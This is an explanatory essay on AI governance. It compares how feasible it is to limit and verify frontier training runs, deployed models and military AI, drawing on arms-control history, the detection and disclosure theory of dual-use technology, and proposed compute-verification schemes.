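# How Governance Prospects Differ Between AI Training Runs, Deployed Applications and Military Uses

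## What makes a technology governable, and what does "AI" cover?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that performs tasks that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a contract or steering a vehicle. AI governance means the laws, treaties, technical standards and company commitments that limit how people build and use it. The field is young and has few results of its own, so its scholars draw heavily on older attempts to control poison gas, nuclear missiles and encryption.

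The term "AI" covers very different activities. A company that trains a large model in a data centre, a firm that offers a chatbot to the public, a police force that scans faces in a station and an army that lets a drone choose its own target are all "using AI". They own different equipment and would lose different things under a rule. A rule's governance target is the specific activity it restrains, and these are four separate targets. They are linked, however, because the same model can be involved in all of them. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example of these links because its public record is unusually full, although newer models have overtaken it.

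### The path of one model

Building a model takes compute, meaning computing work and the specialised chips that do it. In training, software feeds enormous numbers of examples to a network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the network gets something wrong. Those strengths, called model weights, are numbers stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has copied the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

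DeepSeek used far fewer chips. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Training cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, excluding all the earlier research and trial runs.

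Analysts compare training runs by their total FLOP, or the number of arithmetic operations they use. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ using its own formulas. A frontier training run is one near the limit of current capability, and it occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. V3's run was small for a frontier run at the time, though DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models.

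Running a finished model is called inference, and it needs far fewer chips at a time than training. DeepSeek serves V3 from groups of 32 chips that process users' prompts and groups of 144 that generate the replies, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). A provider with millions of users needs many such groups, but someone who wants only one working copy does not.

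A model can reach its users by two routes, and V3 took both. DeepSeek runs it behind a chat app as a hosted model, which users reach through the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor what they ask, block requests or withdraw the model. DeepSeek also published the weights, which makes V3 an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the provider. People often call such models "open source". OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* explains that this term is imprecise because a model has several layers (code, documentation, data, weights) and a developer may publish some and withhold others.

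How a developer releases a model matters a great deal to a regulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily. A public product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content. Someone who downloads only a model's weights gets the model without the other parts of such a system, including safeguards such as the filters.

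Chinese police forces are among the adopters of DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington defence think tank, describes police using the models to compile case data, write incident reports and analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video. Most of these uses are still at the trial stage, and the most common is drafting documents.

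The Chinese military is also trying DeepSeek's models. One of its general hospitals uses a smaller model to suggest treatments, The Independent reported. Because the model runs on local servers, DeepSeek cannot monitor its use. Cheung and Lau found dozens of military procurement documents over six months that asked for DeepSeek-based tools, though Reuters, in a story carried by Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of the tenders. The use of the models in weapons is mostly at the proposal stage. Researchers at Chinese military institutes have written about putting them in drones and fire-control posts, and some warn that V3 can propose overly aggressive target assignments. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it selected and attacked targets with no further human action.

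A rule on training would have to bind one company with 2,048 chips, while a rule on military use would have to bind every army that holds a copy of the trained model.

### Why states banned gas and kept the bomb

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, examined past attempts to limit weapons, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern treaties on land mines, to find out why some worked. They group the causes under desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which may lie in the wounds it causes, its indiscriminate effects or the instability it brings. Feasibility is whether a limit that states want can hold. This depends on how clear it is what the limit forbids, whether forces can comply in practice, whether states can verify each other's conduct and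 how many countries have to take part.

Chemical and nuclear weapons show how desirability affects arms control. Almost every state has agreed to give up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their far more terrible nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value. Gas turned out to be a poor weapon against a prepared enemy. It killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, under 1 percent of the dead, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the longer study behind their article. All the major powers held stocks in the Second World War, but each expected that using them would bring retaliation in kind without changing the result on the battlefield. Their armies did not use gas, apart from Japanese attacks on China, which had none to retaliate with, and a few isolated incidents. Most states therefore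 lost little of military value by agreeing to give up gas in 1993. The nuclear powers would lose a capability that nothing else replaces, and the horror of nuclear weapons has not persuaded them to accept that loss.

Military value only partly explains the contrast between gas and nuclear weapons. Gas had some military use, because the threat of it forces soldiers to wear masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. An ancient taboo on poison also helped bring about the ban. The high military value of nuclear weapons ruled out abolition but still left room for limits. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile numbers, and that only ten countries have ever acquired the bomb, though President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 would have it by the 1970s.

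### Four conditions

Lamberth and Scharre wrote about weapons and states. Adapted to also cover rules on a company's data centre, their factors yield four conditions that favour governance: few actors, verifiability, low stakes for those under the rule, and a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids. Few actors, verifiability and the clear line come directly from feasibility, with companies counted alongside countries. Stakes are what the companies or states under a rule would lose by complying, which extends military value to include revenue. Ability to comply is part of the clear line, because a line does little good if forces keep crossing it by accident. Perceived horribleness is not a separate condition, because it measures how badly people want a rule and in any real case weighs against the stakes.

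The American and Soviet missile treaties set intricate rules about which missiles each side could build. Wartime pressure usually breaks rules of this kind, but these worked, at least for a time, because only two governments had to agree and the limits applied to peacetime arsenals. START I, which entered into force in 1994, let each side send inspectors at short notice and even post them round the clock at certain sites (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The risk of having so few parties is that a single departure ends the arrangement.

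Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can detect that someone has broken a rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors can demand entry at 12 hours' notice, and the member state cannot refuse. By 2022 members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, with inspectors checking the work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, with more than 50,000 staff, which came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. But detecting a violation does not ensure that it stops. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and kept using gas. The treaty's governing body suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia shielded it with vetoes at the UN Security Council.

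Verification does not always require inspectors. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 provided for none, perhaps because rivals could watch each other's battleships under construction. Software is at the other extreme, because a missile with a smart guidance program can look exactly like one without it. How much an outsider can learn also depends on distinguishability, which is how easy it is to tell military from civilian use. Integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, matters too, because the more widely it is used, the more an inspection would reveal.

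Encryption became harder for the US government to restrict as its commercial value grew. Until the 1970s encryption was almost entirely a government activity, so restricting it cost companies almost nothing. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets parties who have never met exchange secrets, and over the next two decades banks, online shops and hospitals came to depend on encryption. The US government classed it as a munition and blocked exports of strong products unless the authorities could obtain a decryption key. American firms lost market share to competitors in countries without these restrictions. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Legislation and free-speech lawsuits weakened the controls, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

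Vermeer treats the episode as a cautionary tale for AI. It doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because encryption software is also hard to contain, and determined users abroad got strong products anyway. Still, there was some agreement on the policy while industry had little to lose, and that agreement broke down as the commercial cost grew.

Complete bans draw a clearer line than partial ones and have generally held better, and poison gas has been subject to both. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of gas by hand, and Germany answered the protests by pointing out, correctly, that the text did not mention canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war and largely held through the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth credit fear of retaliation more than the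 wording, so clarity helped but was not decisive. Restraint on bombing cities, which still allowed attacks on military targets, was much more fragile. It collapsed after August 1940, when German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

A ban can be clear without being broad. The ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. A ban on "AI" would be both broad and vague. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". Those governments instead tried to ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded.

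A governance target that meets all four conditions has better odds than one that meets none. The record doesn't support a stronger claim, because the cases are few, most concern weapons, and several conditions tend to change at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. There are exceptions in both directions. Scharre and Lamberth count the biological weapons ban among the most successful ever, despite its lack of inspectors and the Soviet weapons programme. New START, the last US-Russian missile treaty, had two parties, an inspection system and exact numerical limits, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, three years before the treaty's term ended. President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

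## What goes wrong when AI is scored as one technology?

Most studies of arms control compare a handful of weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe scored every technology with which modern states have armed themselves, from rifles to computer viruses, and checked whether the scores matched the record of treaties. They then extended the pattern to AI and concluded that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". The pattern is real, though less solid than it first appears. The extension to AI is much weaker, because their rules for choosing cases would have excluded AI.

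### Detection and disclosure

Nearly every technology an army uses also has civilian uses, which states rarely want to give up. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this can obstruct an agreement in two ways. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating (the "detection problem"), but the inspections that provide this information may also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty (the "disclosure problem").

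How hard detection is depends on distinguishability. The criteria for it are whether the military and civilian versions look different, come out of different development and production processes, and are deployed differently by their users, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship scores high because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. Chemical weapons score low because the nerve agent sarin is a clear, odourless liquid, as is the common industrial compound ethylene glycol, and much of the equipment in a chemical plant can serve military or civilian purposes.

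Inspections reveal more when a technology is closely integrated into the economy and the armed forces, and integration rises as the technology finds more uses and becomes cheaper. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let inspectors check civilian drone factories. The inspectors would also learn trade secrets about commercial models, how many military drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb first. A nuclear plant is separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little there about anything else. The paper scores military and civilian integration separately and predicts that governments will care most about military secrets.

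Combining high and low scores on the two dimensions gives four zones. The data cover 24 technologies in 29 episodes, because five technologies had scores that changed over time and each of those counts as two episodes, one for each period.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Agreements in three |
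| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Agreements in all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated powers |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | One agreement, with no means of verification |

Long-range rockets show how distinguishability affects arms control, because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while the two governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites, while the missiles sat in underground silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles. Better spy satellites and a more equal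 balance of forces also helped, but a 1971 US intelligence estimate attributed the clearer distinction to changes in the rockets themselves.

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

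These two cases are the best evidence for the theory. The same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, and another with intrusive inspections in 1987, while failing to agree about satellites, so bad relations cannot explain the difference.

Military use of nuclear technology is hard to detect, but inspections for it reveal few other secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only someone inside can tell which it is doing. States accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that they could because the inspectors would learn little about their other military forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to the nuclear industry.

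Most conventional weapons have the reverse problem. Tanks and warplanes are easy to recognise, but an inspector who comes to count them also sees other things the state may want to keep secret. States have therefore relied on their own intelligence services or restricted where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

### How firm is the pattern?

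Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves. A codebook in their online appendix lists what to look for, but the coder still has to weigh the attributes and choose "high" or "low". They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it.

That record is partly a result of the theory predicting "modest" prospects in the two middle zones, where both success and failure can count in its favour. The rocket talks that collapsed in 1964 and the nuclear treaty that succeeded in 1968 fall in the same zone, and both are rated "strong". The theory does predict the form an agreement in these zones will take, such as intrusive inspections for nuclear plants and restricted ones for tanks, and the evidence for that prediction is better.

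From 1953, when the discovery of DNA's structure opened the way to modern biotechnology, chemical and biological weapons have the same scores. Both are hard to distinguish, little integrated in the armed forces and highly integrated in the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons under the detection constraint and biological weapons in the dead zone, based on how the negotiations went. The chemical industry was mature and used to government inspectors, so it accepted international ones. Biotechnology companies had newer secrets to protect and fought inspections. This account is sensible, but it uses the negotiations to choose the zone that is supposed to explain them.

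The dead zone matters most for AI, and it contains only five episodes. States reached an agreement on biological weapons, though a badly flawed one. They considered limits on cyber weapons, satellites and recent drones but failed to agree. For motor vehicles, the paper lists neither an agreement nor any consideration of one. Politics also played a part. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, accepts the theory's account of biotechnology but notes that talks on inspecting biological facilities also broke down over export controls and research on defences against germ weapons. This record supports calling agreement difficult, but not calling the obstacles insurmountable.

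### Engines and armoured vehicles

Vaynman and Volpe expect, in the conclusion of their article, that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code. An outsider would need access to the inner workings to tell them apart. They argue that states will refuse this access because armed forces and companies are also building AI into many other products, and even a limited look at an algorithm could reveal weaknesses in those. A notice for their Stanford talk applies the same reasoning to "AI foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and puts them in the dead zone.

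However, AI is not one of the 24 technologies, and the paper's rules would exclude it. The paper scores only weapons and the vehicles or other platforms that carry them. It leaves out components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support functions such as communications, and methods of production. It describes AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", which puts AI in the same class as electricity.

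Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason for the rule. In their appendix, they quickly score 12 of the excluded technologies and rate ten of them, including semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits any of these technologies. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, but Vaynman and Volpe thought this would overstate the effect of technology, since states gain little from mutual restraint on electricity and have never had much reason to negotiate about it. Similarly, the absence of a treaty on "AI" is weak evidence about whether states could limit a particular use of it.

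They faced a similar choice with information technology, the technology in the data most similar to AI. Information technology serves countless military and civilian purposes "but is not itself a weapon system", so they scored only programs that break into computers or disrupt them. This gave them something specific to score, but the result was no better because cyber weapons still fell in the dead zone.

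The choice of category can also reverse the result. The internal combustion engine, one of the 12 excluded technologies, gets dead-zone scores, and so do motor vehicles. Armoured vehicles run on the same kind of engine but are easy to recognise, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited them and provided for on-site inspections. Anyone who had scored "engines" as one technology would have predicted that such a treaty was impossible.

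Chemistry is a similar case. Armies use chemicals in fuel, explosives and much else, but the score for military integration was low because it covered only chemical warfare agents, which a few specialised units handle. If chemicals in general had been scored, the theory would have put them in the dead zone, although almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scores also go out of date. Vaynman and Volpe split drones and firearms by period, as well as rockets, space technology and biological weapons. Drones were easy to identify as military until the mid-2000s, because civilians had hardly any. The US aviation authority issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. An export-control arrangement from 1987 still limited sales of the largest drones, but by 2012 it covered only 7 percent of the drone systems on the market.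 A forecast based on the 2000 scores would soon have been wrong. Vaynman and Volpe submitted their article in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. They consider that distinct military uses of AI might emerge later, but expect that identifying them would still require access to a system's inner workings.

The argument holds for some rules. If inspectors could check a rule only by reading the code inside another country's weapons, that country would very probably refuse. Other rules don't need such access, since an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without seeing an algorithm. The disclosure problem is also much smaller when a national regulator examines a company's chatbot, because the regulator is not a foreign rival. A theory of agreements between states was never meant to cover that case.

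Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. States would then monitor how a country uses a technology instead of what it owns, but they could respond only after the damage was done. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach to germ weapons, banning their use in war but leaving states free to produce them. If a rule on conduct counts as control, the verdict of "insurmountable" applies to limiting AI capabilities and does not rule out other ways of controlling AI.

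### Several precedents instead of one

Other writers have judged AI by a single precedent instead of a single score, and they disagree about which precedent fits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to cryptography, because both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, and suggested that similar controls might be the default. The nuclear comparison fits frontier training runs, which need scarce and expensive equipment, and the cryptography comparison fits downloaded models, which are files that anyone can copy, like encryption programs.

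Vermeer's report covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, but he argues that even this is "not a monolithic technology", because its applications differ in their users, costs and risks. He compares four precedents by whether they posed security risks, had both military and civilian uses, were expensive to enter and involved physical assets that someone could control. He then matches them to AI under different conditions rather than choosing one.

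An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, might suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes large resources to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses little risk might be governed like the Internet, where engineers and companies set most technical standards by consensus. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific bodies worked out the limits together. He warns against repeating the aggressive export controls on encryption for such AI, because dangerous models might run on ordinary computers and leave governments no equipment to control.

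A single score for how well genetic engineering can be governed would have been wrong about either the early experiments on combining DNA or the later editing of human embryos. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create microbes that cause cancer. They voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Four decades later, scientists called for a similar pause on editing human embryos, but it did not hold. In 2018, a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and he later went to prison for it. Vermeer points out that the earlier debate involved a small community and a technical question about safety, while embryo editing involved more people,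 more money and ethical disputes that nobody could settle.

His matching is partly circular. He defines each kind of AI partly by how governable it is, so AI with controllable equipment naturally suits a system for controlling equipment. He also presents the kinds as possible futures and does not sort existing systems into them. The comparison would be more useful if he started with activities people can identify today, such as training a large model or scanning faces in a station, and then asked which precedent each one resembles.

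Industrial-age diplomats negotiated over specific weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, who compare banning all AI to banning industrialisation, count more than 15 meetings between 1868 and 1938 at which the leading military powers discussed limits on weapons. The resulting treaties covered submarines, aircraft, poison gas and certain bullets, and none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the engine.

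Many of these rules failed in wartime, so regulating a technology piece by piece doesn't guarantee success. But the reasons for failure were specific to each weapon, and an assessment of industry as a whole would have missed them. A submarine, for example, was supposed to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War and found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The rule failed even though submarines were easy to define and could be regulated without restricting civilian shipping. Lamberth and Scharre think such rules might have lasted longer if the balance between submarines and their targets had been different.

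### The case for a single verdict

The industrial comparison makes the case for splitting AI look stronger than it is, because a submarine and a gas shell came from the same economy but shared no working parts, whereas two uses of AI may share almost everything. The same chips can train a medical or a military model, the same engineers can work on both, and a single model may serve both purposes, as with the DeepSeek models that Chinese hospitals and weapons researchers are trying out. Lamberth and Scharre note that the capabilities that make large models useful for ordinary work could also help someone plan a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Software makes the separation even less secure, since a state could pass an inspection and install an update as soon as the inspectors leave. Vermeer acknowledges that his matching works only if developers and regulators can keep the different kinds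 of AI apart.

An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, makes the strongest version of this claim. The essay argues that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over industrial inputs. Its premise agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's exclusion rule, and it is a convincing objection to a treaty on AI as a whole. But those inputs include chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the premise doesn't rule out limits on a particular AI-guided weapon.

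States have governed civilian and military uses separately before, even when both relied on the same inputs. Chlorine is a basic industrial chemical and was also the gas used at Ypres, and the same uranium plant can supply a power station or a bomb. In both cases states wrote rules for the military use, though the rules required more intrusive inspections. AI differs in how quickly and cheaply a model can move from one use to another. If people regularly get around limits on one use by way of another, scoring the two separately will make each look more governable than it is. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pairs of uses.

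Analysts can also choose categories that favour their conclusions. Someone who is free to divide AI in any way can keep narrowing the categories until one looks governable. Every army might agree to ban an AI weapon that none of them wanted, but that would not show that they could agree to limit the ones they do want. Sceptics can instead choose a category as wide as "military AI", which will always include something that no inspector could check. Even careful scholars have some of this freedom. Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of drones at 2006, which puts the export limits of 1987 in one period and the lack of new agreements in the next, and this fits their theory. They had a reason for the date, but others might have chosen a different one.

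### A test for separate targets

Three criteria limit this freedom. Two activities deserve separate scores when different actors carry them out, breaking a rule would leave different evidence, and different parties would lose by complying. These criteria correspond to the number of actors, verifiability and stakes, which are three of the four conditions for governance. If two activities are alike in all three respects, giving them different scores only reflects the analyst's choice of labels. The fourth condition, a clear line, doesn't help in choosing categories, because anyone can draw a clear line around something trivial.

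Frontier training and autonomous weapons clearly qualify as separate categories. A few companies with thousands of advanced chips do the training, a violation would show up in chips and electricity use, and developers would lose revenue under restrictions. Armies use the weapons, the evidence lies in how a weapon behaves or in its software, and restrictions would reduce military capability. AI-guided crossbows don't qualify as a category of their own, because the actors and the evidence would be the same as for any other autonomous weapon. The only difference is that nobody would lose anything by giving them up. Two programs on the same headquarters computers, one choosing targets and the other planning supplies, also don't qualify as separate categories, though less obviously. The harm they could do is very different, but the same army runs both, and an outsider would need access to the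 same machines to check either.

The three parts of the test don't always matter equally. The Soviet and American governments owned both missiles and space rockets throughout the Cold War, so a test that strictly required different actors would have treated missiles and space rockets as one technology. They became separable once outside observers could tell them apart. Between states, then, different evidence can sometimes be enough to separate two uses of a technology.

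A category that passes the test warrants its own score, but that score can still be poor, as it is for cyber weapons. A category can also stop passing the test. Military drones were a separate category until civilian drones became common. After that, the same drone could, with a few modifications, help with disaster relief or drop munitions on a battlefield.

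## Can frontier training runs be limited and checked?

Training a frontier model takes a large building, thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and few organisations can pay for all three. Many proposals for binding limits on AI therefore start with training, where inspectors would have something physical to inspect. So far no government has capped the size of a training run. Some laws use training compute, but only to decide which developers have to follow certain safety rules.

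### Who can train at the frontier

Five developers made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used model from 2022) that would have the same computing power. Its median estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. All five developers are American companies or parts of one.

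OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This helps regulators, who can ask the owners of the chips what their customers are doing with them.

Chinese developers have much less hardware than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and an Epoch AI list puts one of Alibaba's at about 130,000. The largest site in the world, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million. The gap depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. But it calculates that US sales of three million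 Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most developers near the frontier, but it would also need cooperation from countries where foreign companies can rent chips. One site in Johor, Malaysia, held about 280,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, more than the Huawei and Alibaba sites combined.

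The number of developers a rule covers also depends on its compute threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule would bind only a handful of companies if regulators kept raising the threshold as frontier training runs grew, but it would soon bind many more if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP.

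### What a large run looks like from outside

Suppose a rule covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip such as the H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that each one averages 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

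With 30,000 chips, that comes to 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. To finish in nine months, this run would need at least 10,500 chips. A government secretly breaking a ban might be more patient than a company in a race, so the economic limit is a weaker guide to how long it would train.

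The electricity is harder to hide than the chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing equipment at the five sites with the most power draws 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 30,000 chips would draw 24 to 38 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, bringing the whole site to about 30 to 57 megawatts, roughly the consumption of a small city such as Albany, New York. Outsiders can often detect power use on this scale. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's site from satellite images, the cooling equipment, company statements and what it knew about the chips.

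It is much harder to tell from outside what a site is doing. The 30,000 chips in the example are only 2 percent of Colossus 2. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for the same run at the same efficiency, it would take about two days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could already repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Satellites can find the sites where someone could break a training rule, but an undeclared run inside a known data centre would look like the site's ordinary work.

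### Declared and undeclared computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mostly from the American think tank RAND, worked out how inspectors might deal with this. They reviewed the technical literature and interviewed 18 experts. They assumed the inspectors would face a government determined to cheat.

The proposed process starts with declarations. Companies that own or use large numbers of AI chips would report, in confidence, where the chips are and how they have been used, including the data, the code and the resulting model weights. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work happened as described and whether it complied with the rules. A company might, for example, describe its training run truthfully even though the model never passed a required safety test. Inspectors would also look for undeclared work, on both known and unknown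 chips. A cheater needs to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle be sufficient on its own, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips accept only approved software and keep records of their work | Some versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
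| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signs of activity, which analysts compare with the declared total | Needs research and perhaps millions of devices |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence, with legal protection or rewards | Ready for use |
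| Interviews | Inspectors question employees within agreed limits | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Established practice |

Inspectors could combine the sensors with a spot check. They would rerun random segments of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly match. The sensors would then show whether the site had used much more computing power than the declared work required.

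The three technical layers are unfinished and would be expensive. Chips without strong enough security features might need replacing, and Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost about $120 billion. Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of device in 2024, while Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

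The three human layers rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. It is hard to know how much protection this gives. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff. Baker and colleagues point out that AI may also reduce the number of people involved. Epoch AI found that by October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The methods that are ready now could lose much of their value before the technical ones can replace them.

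All six layers are meant for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose this scale because checking smaller activities would intrude on ordinary computing, and small violations could go undetected within the measurement error. Their system would therefore not reliably catch someone training a small, specialised model or running a few copies of a powerful one. Work spread across many locations still counts as large-scale if one organisation controls the chips.

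Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry more about training divided among smaller sites. They expect violators of a ban to spread out their work, and suggest inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Six such sites would be enough for the 96-day run. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, since only a few companies make advanced chips.

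That would require much better control than governments have now. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the difference is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips, more than three times as many as the run in the example needs. The trade figures do not show who received the chips or whether anyone could assemble them in one place.

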